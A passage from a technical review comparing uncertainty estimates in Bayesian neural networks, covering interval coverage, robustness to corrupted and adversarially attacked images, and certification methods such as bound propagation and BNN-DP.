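Gibson and colleagues measured how often intervals computed from noisy data covered a known function, sin(x). Their method, Ribbon, imitates retraining the network many times with random weights on the training examples. Without retraining, it uses the gradients and curvature at the trained network to estimate how far each retraining would move the network's weights.

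All the methods used a network with one hidden layer of ten units. The table shows how often each method's 90% intervals contained the true function, averaged over ten trials. The time includes producing the uncertainty estimates but not training the original network.

| Method | Coverage within the training range | Coverage outside it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 18% | 37% | 2.1 s |
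| Retraining on resampled data | 74% | 61% | 4.1 s |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 88% | 0% | 0.43 s |
| Laplace approximation | 75% | 75% | 0.01 s |
| Ribbon | 90% | 86% | 0.03 s |
| HMC | 82% | 96% | 19 s |

On this network, which has only 31 parameters, Ribbon's coverage within the training range is closer to 90% than that of any other method, including HMC, the only one here designed to sample the exact posterior. But the models assumed constant noise, while the noise in the data varied with x, and even exact posterior intervals can have the wrong coverage when the model is wrong. Ribbon also had an advantage in a test of coverage, because its inventors calibrated a setting that controls the overall width of its intervals.

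The ensemble did much better on California house prices, where its 90% predictive intervals contained 91.4% of new observations, the same share as Ribbon's. Those intervals include the noise in the data, which can hide errors in the uncertainty about the function, as in the one-weight model.

The Laplace figures for house prices need checking. Reported coverage was 92.0% for familiar points, 99.2% for unfamiliar ones and 95.8% overall. The other methods' figures imply that roughly 82% of the points were familiar, which would put Laplace's overall coverage at about 93%.

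Two tests on simulated physics reached opposite conclusions about dropout and ensembles. *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (2026) tested networks that learn to solve physical equations, with a coverage target of 90%. Dropout covered 18% at a dropout rate of 0.01 and 43% at 0.20, but the higher rate reduced accuracy. Ensembles covered 52% with two members, 68% with five and 72% with seven.

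The ensembles fall short partly because they have few members. If the intervals are the usual mean plus or minus 1.645 standard deviations, even five draws from the correct normal distribution would give only about 79% coverage on average. That accounts for about half of the gap between 68% and 90%. The rest must come from something else, such as errors that all the members share.

Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, found shared errors in a network that predicts how far a car's bumper beam deforms in a crash. The network was trained on 85 simulations and tested on five others, at 101 moments in each. The intervals spanned two standard deviations either side of the mean, which should cover about 95% of the points. Dropout with learned rates covered 100%, while a ten-member ensemble covered 42%.

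The ensemble's predictions were still more accurate than dropout's, with an average error of 2.9% compared with 4.5%. In two of the five test simulations, its members made nearly the same wrong predictions, and coverage was only 5% and 6%. In the other three, coverage was 65% to 67%, largely because one badly trained member's predictions differed from the rest and widened the intervals.

Learning the dropout rates doesn't obviously explain why dropout did so well. The learned rates were between about 0.08 and 0.14, and a fixed rate of 0.10, which is within that range, gave only 31% coverage in the test on physical equations. The crash test followed a single point on the beam, and successive positions of that point are closely related, so its 505 comparisons amount to far fewer independent ones.

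### Few labels

In materials science, researchers often have to choose the next experiment after only a few measurements. *Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science* (Alvi and Arróyave, 2026) tested Monte Carlo dropout, HMC and Gaussian processes on such problems.

The researchers also used a language model to write the weights of a small network from a description of the task. They then trained the dropout network to correct the small network's predictions. With 10 or 20 labelled materials, this raised the correlation between the predicted and true rankings of candidate materials from 0.54 to 0.65.

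HMC's rankings were less accurate than dropout's, with a correlation of 0.45. Centring HMC's Gaussian weight prior on the network written by the language model reduced the correlation to 0.21. Alvi and Arróyave say that the written networks use a few units with large weights, so the prior holds the rest of the network near zero. They therefore recommend using a written network for starting predictions rather than as the centre of a weight prior.

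A method can rank better but give worse intervals. On the alloy problems with five labels, a Gaussian process without a written network had a ranking correlation of 0.34, and its 95% intervals covered 76% of held-out values. Rescaling a written network's output to fit the five labels, then modeling the remaining errors with the Gaussian process, raised the correlation to 0.64. Coverage fell to 63% because the intervals left out the uncertainty about the rescaling. Including that uncertainty raised coverage to 79%. With 20 labels, coverage was between 66% and 69% in every version.

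### Intervals for class probabilities

*probly* includes a test similar to checking a credible interval for a class probability. For microscope images of mouse bone, each with about 15 human labels, it takes the range from the lowest to the highest probability that ten networks give each of three classes. These ranges contained the proportions of human labels for all three classes in only 3.6% of images. On a synthetic collection of coloured shapes, the figure was 30.5%.

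If the ten outputs and the true probability were independent draws from the same distribution, the range for a single class would contain the true probability about 82% of the time. Covering all three classes at once is harder, and proportions estimated from 15 labels have a standard error of up to 13 percentage points. Even so, 3.6% is very low. The ranges were about 12 percentage points wide on average.

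Wider ranges contain the target value more often but are less informative. On a small set of medical scans, another method's ranges contained the human proportions 83% of the time, compared with 27% for the ensemble's, but they averaged 67 percentage points wide.

### Cost and quality together

The table below combines figures from these comparisons. The studies used different problems and hardware, so comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons between studies. The memory column shows how many sets of weights each method stores, because none of the figures are for memory use in bytes. Percentages in brackets are coverage targets, and a dash means there is no figure.

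| Method | Training or fitting time | Passes per prediction | Memory | Coverage | Calibration error, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | ImageNet 3 h; CIFAR-10 0.5 h | 1 | 1 set | – | – |
| Mean-field network | – | 100 | 1 set of means and 1 of standard deviations | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Crash 2.6 h | Crash 50; images 100 | 1 set | Crash 100% (95%); sin(x) 88% (90%) | 0.130 |
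| Deep ensemble | Ten members: ImageNet 25 h; CIFAR-10 5 h; crash 10 h on a faster chip | 1 per member | 1 set per member | Crash 42% (95%); equations, five members, 68% (90%); sin(x) 18% (90%) | 0.098 |
| Laplace approximation | sin(x) 0.01 s after training | – | 1 set plus curvature | sin(x) 75% (90%) | 0.079 |
| Ribbon | sin(x) 0.03 s after training | – | 1 set plus curvature | sin(x) 90% (90%) | 0.080 |
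| HMC | sin(x) 19 s | 1 per sample | 1 set per sample | sin(x) 82% (90%) | – |

If a network is already trained, the Laplace approximation and Ribbon add the least fitting time. However, their coverage figures come from a tiny network, and the curvature calculation is much harder in a large one. An ensemble is a good choice when better predictions justify the extra training, but its intervals need to be checked on held-out data. Dropout's intervals need the same check, because their coverage ranged from 0% outside the training range in the sin(x) test to 100% in the crash test.

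### Large language models

These comparisons do not rank methods for large language models. *probly* includes such models only in a demonstration, which generates several answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. This measures how much the answers vary under one fixed set of weights, not uncertainty about the weights.

Most measurements of Bayesian methods on language models are the accuracy and calibration results for low-rank adapters described earlier. Separate studies tested Laplace-LoRA and the LoRA version of IVON on different models and questions, so their figures can't be compared directly. Measuring whether a credible interval contains the true probability of an answer would require a language dataset like CIFAR-10H, with many human answers to each question.

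## Do the intervals hold when inputs shift or are attacked?

A coverage test on held-out data is weak evidence of how well the intervals hold for inputs from a different source. In use, a lens gets dirty, a hospital buys a new scanner, or someone alters an image to fool the classifier. Researchers often recommend Bayesian methods for such cases because the sampled networks' predictions should differ on unfamiliar inputs.

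### Corrupted images

Izmailov and colleagues tested their HMC samples on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with noise, blur, pixelation and other corruptions at five levels of intensity. SGLD and deep ensembles were consistently more robust than HMC across 16 kinds of corruption. Even a single trained network did better than HMC at high intensities.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, report that HMC was more accurate than a single network on clean images, but on the most heavily pixelated images HMC had an accuracy of 44% and the single network 69%.

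HMC could still detect unfamiliar images. Its detection score for telling CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers was 0.881, compared with 0.853 for the ensemble. But it had trouble classifying noisy images of familiar objects, such as cats and trucks.

### Weights that keep their prior

The follow-up paper attributes the failure to pixels that never change in the training data. In MNIST, the corner pixels of every training image are black (value zero). The first-layer weights attached to them are always multiplied by zero, so they don't affect the likelihood. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for these weights is exactly the prior. HMC therefore draws them at random from N(0, s²), while weight decay sets them to zero in the MAP estimate.

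These random weights do no harm until a corrupted image brightens the corners. Suppose a ReLU unit receives −1 from the rest of the image, so it outputs zero. Noise then raises 100 black corner pixels to a brightness of 0.3, and each of their weights is a draw from N(0, 1). Their total contribution is a draw from N(0, 9), which raises the unit's average output from 0 to 0.76, while the same unit in the MAP network still outputs zero.

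The mean prediction shifts in this example because the ReLU is nonlinear. In a linear model, the random contributions average out, so they widen the interval without moving the mean. Suppose y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + noise, with the usual four observations at x₁ = 1 and x₂ always zero in training. The posterior is N(0.8, 0.2) for w₁ and still N(0, 1) for w₂. At the new input (1, 1), the mean output remains 0.8, but the 95% credible interval widens from ±0.88 to ±2.15, as it should, because the training data contain no information about w₂.

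Black pixels are the simplest case. Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same thing happens along any direction in which the training inputs don't vary, for example when two pixels always have equal brightness. In a convolutional network, it happens along directions in which the small patches processed by each filter don't vary. A small training set leaves many such directions. With 100 training images of 784 pixels, a hidden unit's weights and bias keep their prior along at least 685 of 785 directions.

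They tested this explanation by projecting the first-layer weights onto directions in which MNIST images vary little. Along those directions, the HMC weights had almost exactly the same spread as the prior, while the MAP weights were close to zero. Adding noise along these directions reduced HMC's accuracy but not the MAP network's. Noise along the directions of greatest variation affected both about equally.

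Other tests fit the same pattern. HMC was competitive on rotated, sheared or shifted digits, changes that mostly preserve the dependencies between pixels. A heavier-tailed prior doesn't solve the problem. With fog or increased brightness, the accuracy of a convolutional network sampled under a Laplace prior fell to the level of guessing, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90%. Cooling the posterior doesn't generally help either. A temperature of 0.01 helped with some kinds of noise, hurt with brightness and stripes, and made little difference on average.

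Ensembles avoid HMC's weakness because each member is close to a MAP estimate, with its unused weights near zero. An anchored ensemble holds those weights at random draws from the prior, so it should share the weakness. Mean-field VI may share it too, since it returns the weight of a black pixel to the prior. But when the unconstrained direction involves several weights, mean-field VI can wrongly shrink the variance along it, as in the earlier two-weight example, and here that error would protect the predictions.

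### A prior fitted to the inputs

The proposed repair is a different Gaussian prior for the first layer, called EmpCov:

p(w) = N(0, αΣ + εI),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small constant. Along a direction in which the inputs never vary, the prior variance is only ε. In the ReLU example, ε = 0.01 would cut the standard deviation of the noise from 3 to 0.3, and the unit's average output would stay practically at zero. The prior uses the inputs but not the labels.

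Izmailov and colleagues tested this prior with a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional one on CIFAR-10. It improved HMC's accuracy under most kinds of shift, especially noise, and made HMC competitive with deep ensembles. But HMC still did worse than the MAP network on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, and a convolutional network on MNIST needed a second prior that also constrains the sum of the weights. All the networks were small, and each was sampled with a single chain of 100 iterations.

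The repair can make the interval too narrow. In the linear example, a prior variance of 0.01 for w₂ shrinks the interval at (1, 1) from ±2.15 to ±0.90. The narrower interval is better if x₂ is just dirt on the lens, but overconfident if x₂ is a real cause that happened not to vary in training. EmpCov in effect assumes that whatever never changed in the training data doesn't matter, and the data can't test that assumption.

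### Can averaging hide the gradient from an attacker?

An adversarial attack changes an input slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that the network makes a wrong prediction. Many attacks compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and use it to choose how to change each pixel to raise the loss most.

Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, argued that averaging over the posterior removes this gradient. Their argument has three steps:

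1. With unlimited data and a very wide, fully trained network, every network in the posterior has zero loss on all realistic inputs. The loss can't rise as one realistic image changes into another, so its gradient can only point away from the set of realistic images.
2. For each such network, there is another that gives the same outputs on realistic inputs and has the opposite gradient. To construct it, we add a function that is zero on realistic inputs and slopes the other way beyond them. A wide enough network can represent the result.
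3. Under a uniform prior, both networks have the same posterior density because they fit the data equally well. Their gradients cancel in the average.

This relies on the same freedom in the weights that hurt HMC on corrupted images. In the linear example, the slope of the output along x₂ is w₂, which is as likely to be positive as negative. An attacker who averages this slope over the posterior gets zero, which gives no direction in which to change x₂.

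The second step leaves a gap, because every network can have an opposite without equal amounts of posterior probability lying on each side. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) describes the earlier cancellation result as a conjecture and proves it for infinitely wide networks with Gaussian weight priors. The proof assumes that the realistic inputs form a flat subspace, which is unlikely for real images.

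Even where the theorem holds, a zero gradient at one point doesn't mean the prediction is stable around it. In the ReLU example, brightening the black pixels by a tiny amount leaves the unit's average output flat, but brightening them to 0.3 raises it to 0.76.

Carbone and colleagues also tested HMC on a network of about 1.8 million weights and VI on a smaller one. The average gradient shrank as they included more posterior samples, but the gradients of single networks did not. They concluded that two popular attacks fail against Bayesian networks. On MNIST, they reported accuracy under attack of at least 96% for HMC and over 93% for VI.

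### The rerun

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found errors in the published code that had weakened the attacks. Very large scores had caused numerical overflow, so for many images the computed gradient was zero when the real one was not. The code had also averaged the gradients of separate networks instead of using the gradient of the loss of their averaged prediction. After correcting these errors, they attacked the networks again with a standard method that takes many small steps. HMC's accuracy fell from 96% on clean images to 2%, and VI's from 97% to 0.1%.

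They don't dispute the theory for the infinite limit, but they argue that it doesn't explain the experimental results, which came from faulty tests. Bortolussi and colleagues had also reported that Bayesian networks resist attacks that don't use gradients. But resisting one attack is weak evidence of robustness when another attack, under the same limits on the size of the change, succeeds almost every time.

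Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks. In the table, all images are from MNIST except the clothing images in the last two columns. The attacker knows the network completely and can draw samples from its posterior. Function-space VI measures divergence between functions instead of weights.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Rejection score, attacked digits | Rejection score, clothing | Rejection score, attacked clothing |
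|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3% | 0.6% | 60 | 84 | 47 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4% | 0.5% | 27 | 84 | 20 |
| Mean-field VI | 99.2% | 0.6% | 20 | 84 | 18 |
| Function-space VI | 99.3% | 0.6% | 18 | 84 | 15 |
| Single network | 99.3% | 1.1% | – | – | – |

Averaging over the posterior gave no protection that a single network lacks. The results on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 were similar.

### Does the uncertainty give the attack away?

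A wrong prediction does less harm if it comes with high uncertainty. The rejection scores test whether it does, using half ordinary digits and half problem images. Each is a selective prediction score like those in the previous section, in percent, where the images with the highest total uncertainty are refused first. A perfect detector would score about 87.5, random refusal 50, and a detector that always refuses the ordinary digits first 12.5.

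The attack on the digits in the table aimed both to change the label and to lower the uncertainty. With the three approximate methods, the classifier was more certain about altered digits than about ordinary ones. HMC scored 60, a little better than chance, which doesn't fit Feng and colleagues' statement that all the methods came close to the minimum. On Fashion-MNIST, HMC scored 41, worse than chance but well above the other methods.

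The approximate methods also scored below 50 when the attack aimed only at the label and ignored uncertainty. Against a weak, single-step attack, every method scored at least 75, so anyone who tests only against weak attacks may conclude that uncertainty detects attacks well. A 2018 study of dropout reported that epistemic uncertainty helps to detect altered photographs of cats and dogs, but after Feng and colleagues corrected its code, detection was no better than random.

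The last two columns of the table cover images that don't belong to any class. All four methods rejected clothing images well until an attacker altered those images to look familiar. Even HMC then did slightly worse than rejecting images at random.

A confident wrong average also limits where the credible interval can lie. Suppose an attack raises the averaged probability of the wrong class to 99%. At most 2.5% of the posterior can then give that class a probability below 60%, since otherwise the average would be lower. The equal-tailed 95% credible interval for the wrong class therefore lies above 60%, and the interval for the right class lies below 40%. This means the interval can't be used to detect an attack that has moved nearly all the sampled networks together.

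### Two kinds of guarantee

Attacks can show that a network is fragile, but a failed attack doesn't show that it is safe. Certification means trying to prove that no input within a given region can cause a bad output. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) defines two properties in terms of a set of inputs T, such as all images within a small distance of a given one, and a set of safe outputs S.

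Probabilistic robustness is the posterior probability that a sampled network is safe for the whole region:

P_safe(T, S) = P(f(x, w) is in S for every x in T).

Decision robustness means that the final decision stays in S for every x in T. This decision is the posterior mean of the output in regression and the class with the highest averaged probability in classification.

In the one-weight model, with posterior N(0.8, 0.2), let T be the inputs from 0.9 to 1.1 and S the outputs from 0 to 2. A weight is safe if it lies between 0 and 2/1.1 = 1.82, so P_safe is 95%. The posterior mean output ranges from 0.72 to 0.88, so the decision is safe too. If we narrow S to outputs from 0.5 to 1.1, the decision is still safe, but P_safe drops to 38%. A decision can therefore be robust even when most of the networks averaged to make it violate the requirement.

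### Boxes of weights

Nobody can check every weight setting in a network one at a time. Wicker and colleagues check whole boxes of them:

1. Draw a weight setting from the posterior and put a box around it, allowing each weight to vary by a fixed margin.
2. Find limits on the output for every input in T and every weight setting in the box. This is bound propagation. The product of a weight and an input takes its extreme values at the ends of their ranges, so the method computes four products, keeps the smallest and largest, adds up the limits for each unit, applies the activation function and moves to the next layer.
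3. If the limits lie inside S, mark the box as safe.
4. Add up the posterior probabilities of the safe boxes, allowing for any overlap. The total is a lower bound on P_safe.

The method computes an upper bound from boxes in which every weight setting is certain to fail. For decision robustness, it averages the worst output of each box, weighted by the box's probability, and assumes the worst possible output for the part of the posterior outside the boxes.

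In the one-weight example with S from 0 to 2, the box of weights from 0.4 to 1.2 gives outputs from 0.36 to 1.32, so the box is safe. It holds 63% of the posterior. Adding boxes from 0 to 0.4 and from 1.2 to 1.8 raises the lower bound to 95.1%, just below the true value of 95.2%.

The largest experiment used 40 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with one hidden layer of 125 units. Wicker and colleagues divided the possible encounters into 1.8 million regions. They certified 74% as safe, with P_safe above 0.98, and 21% as unsafe, with P_safe below 0.05. This took 61 hours on parallel hardware, or about half a second of computation per region. The networks' ordinary accuracy was 92%, so they estimated that about 18% of decisions were correct but not robust.

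These percentages need checking, because the stated settings can't produce them. The method used five boxes per region with a margin of 2.5 standard deviations, so each box holds at most 98.8% of each weight's distribution. The posterior treats the weights as independent, and Wicker and colleagues give roughly 5,000 weights for these networks. A box therefore holds at most 0.988⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²⁷, of the posterior, and five boxes can't add up to 98%. A single box would need a margin of about 4.6 standard deviations to hold that much, which would make the limits on the output much looser.

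HMC avoids this difficulty because it represents the posterior as a finite list of samples, so each box can shrink to a single point. Certifying a region then took 0.07 seconds. But the guarantee covers only the sampled networks, not the parts of the posterior that the chain missed.

Image networks were harder to certify. A digit classifier with 128 hidden units took about 25 seconds per image on one processor core. The largest network, with 471,000 weights, distinguished two kinds of traffic sign. Wicker and colleagues certified 54% of 250 test images against changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range, at about 34 seconds each. To get any certificates, they had to train the network for robustness, which cut its accuracy from 98% to 72%. That is poor for a choice between two classes, and they concede that it isn't good enough for use. The same problem with the boxes' probabilities also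 applies to these larger networks whenever the posterior is an independent normal distribution.

### Averaging one layer at a time

Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023), in *BNN-DP*, certify decisions without boxes in the full weight space. Their method uses dynamic programming, which splits a large problem into a chain of smaller ones. Let V_k(z) be the average final output when the values entering layer k are z. Starting from the last layer, the method works backwards:

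V_{k−1}(z) = E[V_k(output of layer k−1 for input z)],

where the average is over the weights of layer k−1 only. After the first layer, this gives the average prediction of the whole network. The formula is exact if weights in different layers are independent, as they are in mean-field VI.

Computing each V_k exactly is infeasible, so BNN-DP bounds it above and below with piecewise linear functions. Good bounds are easy to find for a ReLU unit with a normally distributed input, because its mean output has a simple formula. A normal distribution is unbounded, so any finite box leaves out its tails. BNN-DP bounds their contribution separately, so that the guarantee covers the entire approximate posterior. This works because the normal density falls much faster than a linear function grows.

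Adams and colleagues compare with an older method that cuts off each weight's distribution at three or five standard deviations and looks for the worst combination of the remaining weights. In the one-weight example, a cut at three standard deviations leaves weights from −0.54 to 2.14, and the most extreme outputs over T are −0.60 and 2.36. Averaging over the weight first gives a range of 0.72 to 0.88. The cut also discards most of the posterior in larger networks. For two hidden layers of 48 units, they calculate that the part within three standard deviations holds only 0.1% of the posterior probability.

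The table shows the width of the certified range for the average prediction on a robot arm data set. The networks have 256 units per layer, and the input regions are smaller for deeper networks.

| Hidden layers | Size of input change | BNN-DP | Older method, cut at three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.040 | 24.7 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.97 | 2,716 |
| 3 | 0.0005 | 69 | 22 million |

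BNN-DP gives far tighter bounds, though on this data set it took 13 seconds on average compared with about 8. But its range grows from 0.04 to 69 as layers are added, even though the inputs may vary only a twentieth as much. The bound for three layers of this width therefore has little practical use.

On MNIST, the largest change that BNN-DP could certify averaged 0.015 for networks with one hidden layer of 64 units and 0.003 for those with three. Feng and colleagues' attacks on MNIST allowed changes of 0.3. For small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, BNN-DP took less than two seconds on average, compared with more than 200 for the older method, but it certified changes of only about 0.0001. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 256 steps, that is a small fraction of one step, so the guarantee doesn't cover any change that an image file could store.

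### Certificates and credible intervals

Certifying a decision bounds how much the posterior average varies over a region of inputs, but not the spread around that average, which a credible interval measures at a single input. A network's decision could therefore be certified even if its credible intervals were very wide throughout the region.

Probabilistic robustness is closer to a credible interval. If P_safe is at least 95% for outputs between two limits, those limits form a simultaneous credible band of constant height over the region. In the one-weight model, the pointwise interval at x = 1 runs from −0.08 to 1.68, while the certified limits of 0 and 2 hold for all inputs from 0.9 to 1.1 at once. The certificate therefore covers any input an attacker might choose in that range, which sampling at a few points can't do.

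The certificate depends on the interval's assumptions, though. The 95% is a probability under the computed posterior, which is the approximation for VI and the stored samples for HMC. If that posterior concentrates on wrong values throughout the region, the true function can lie outside the limits even when the certificate is mathematically correct.
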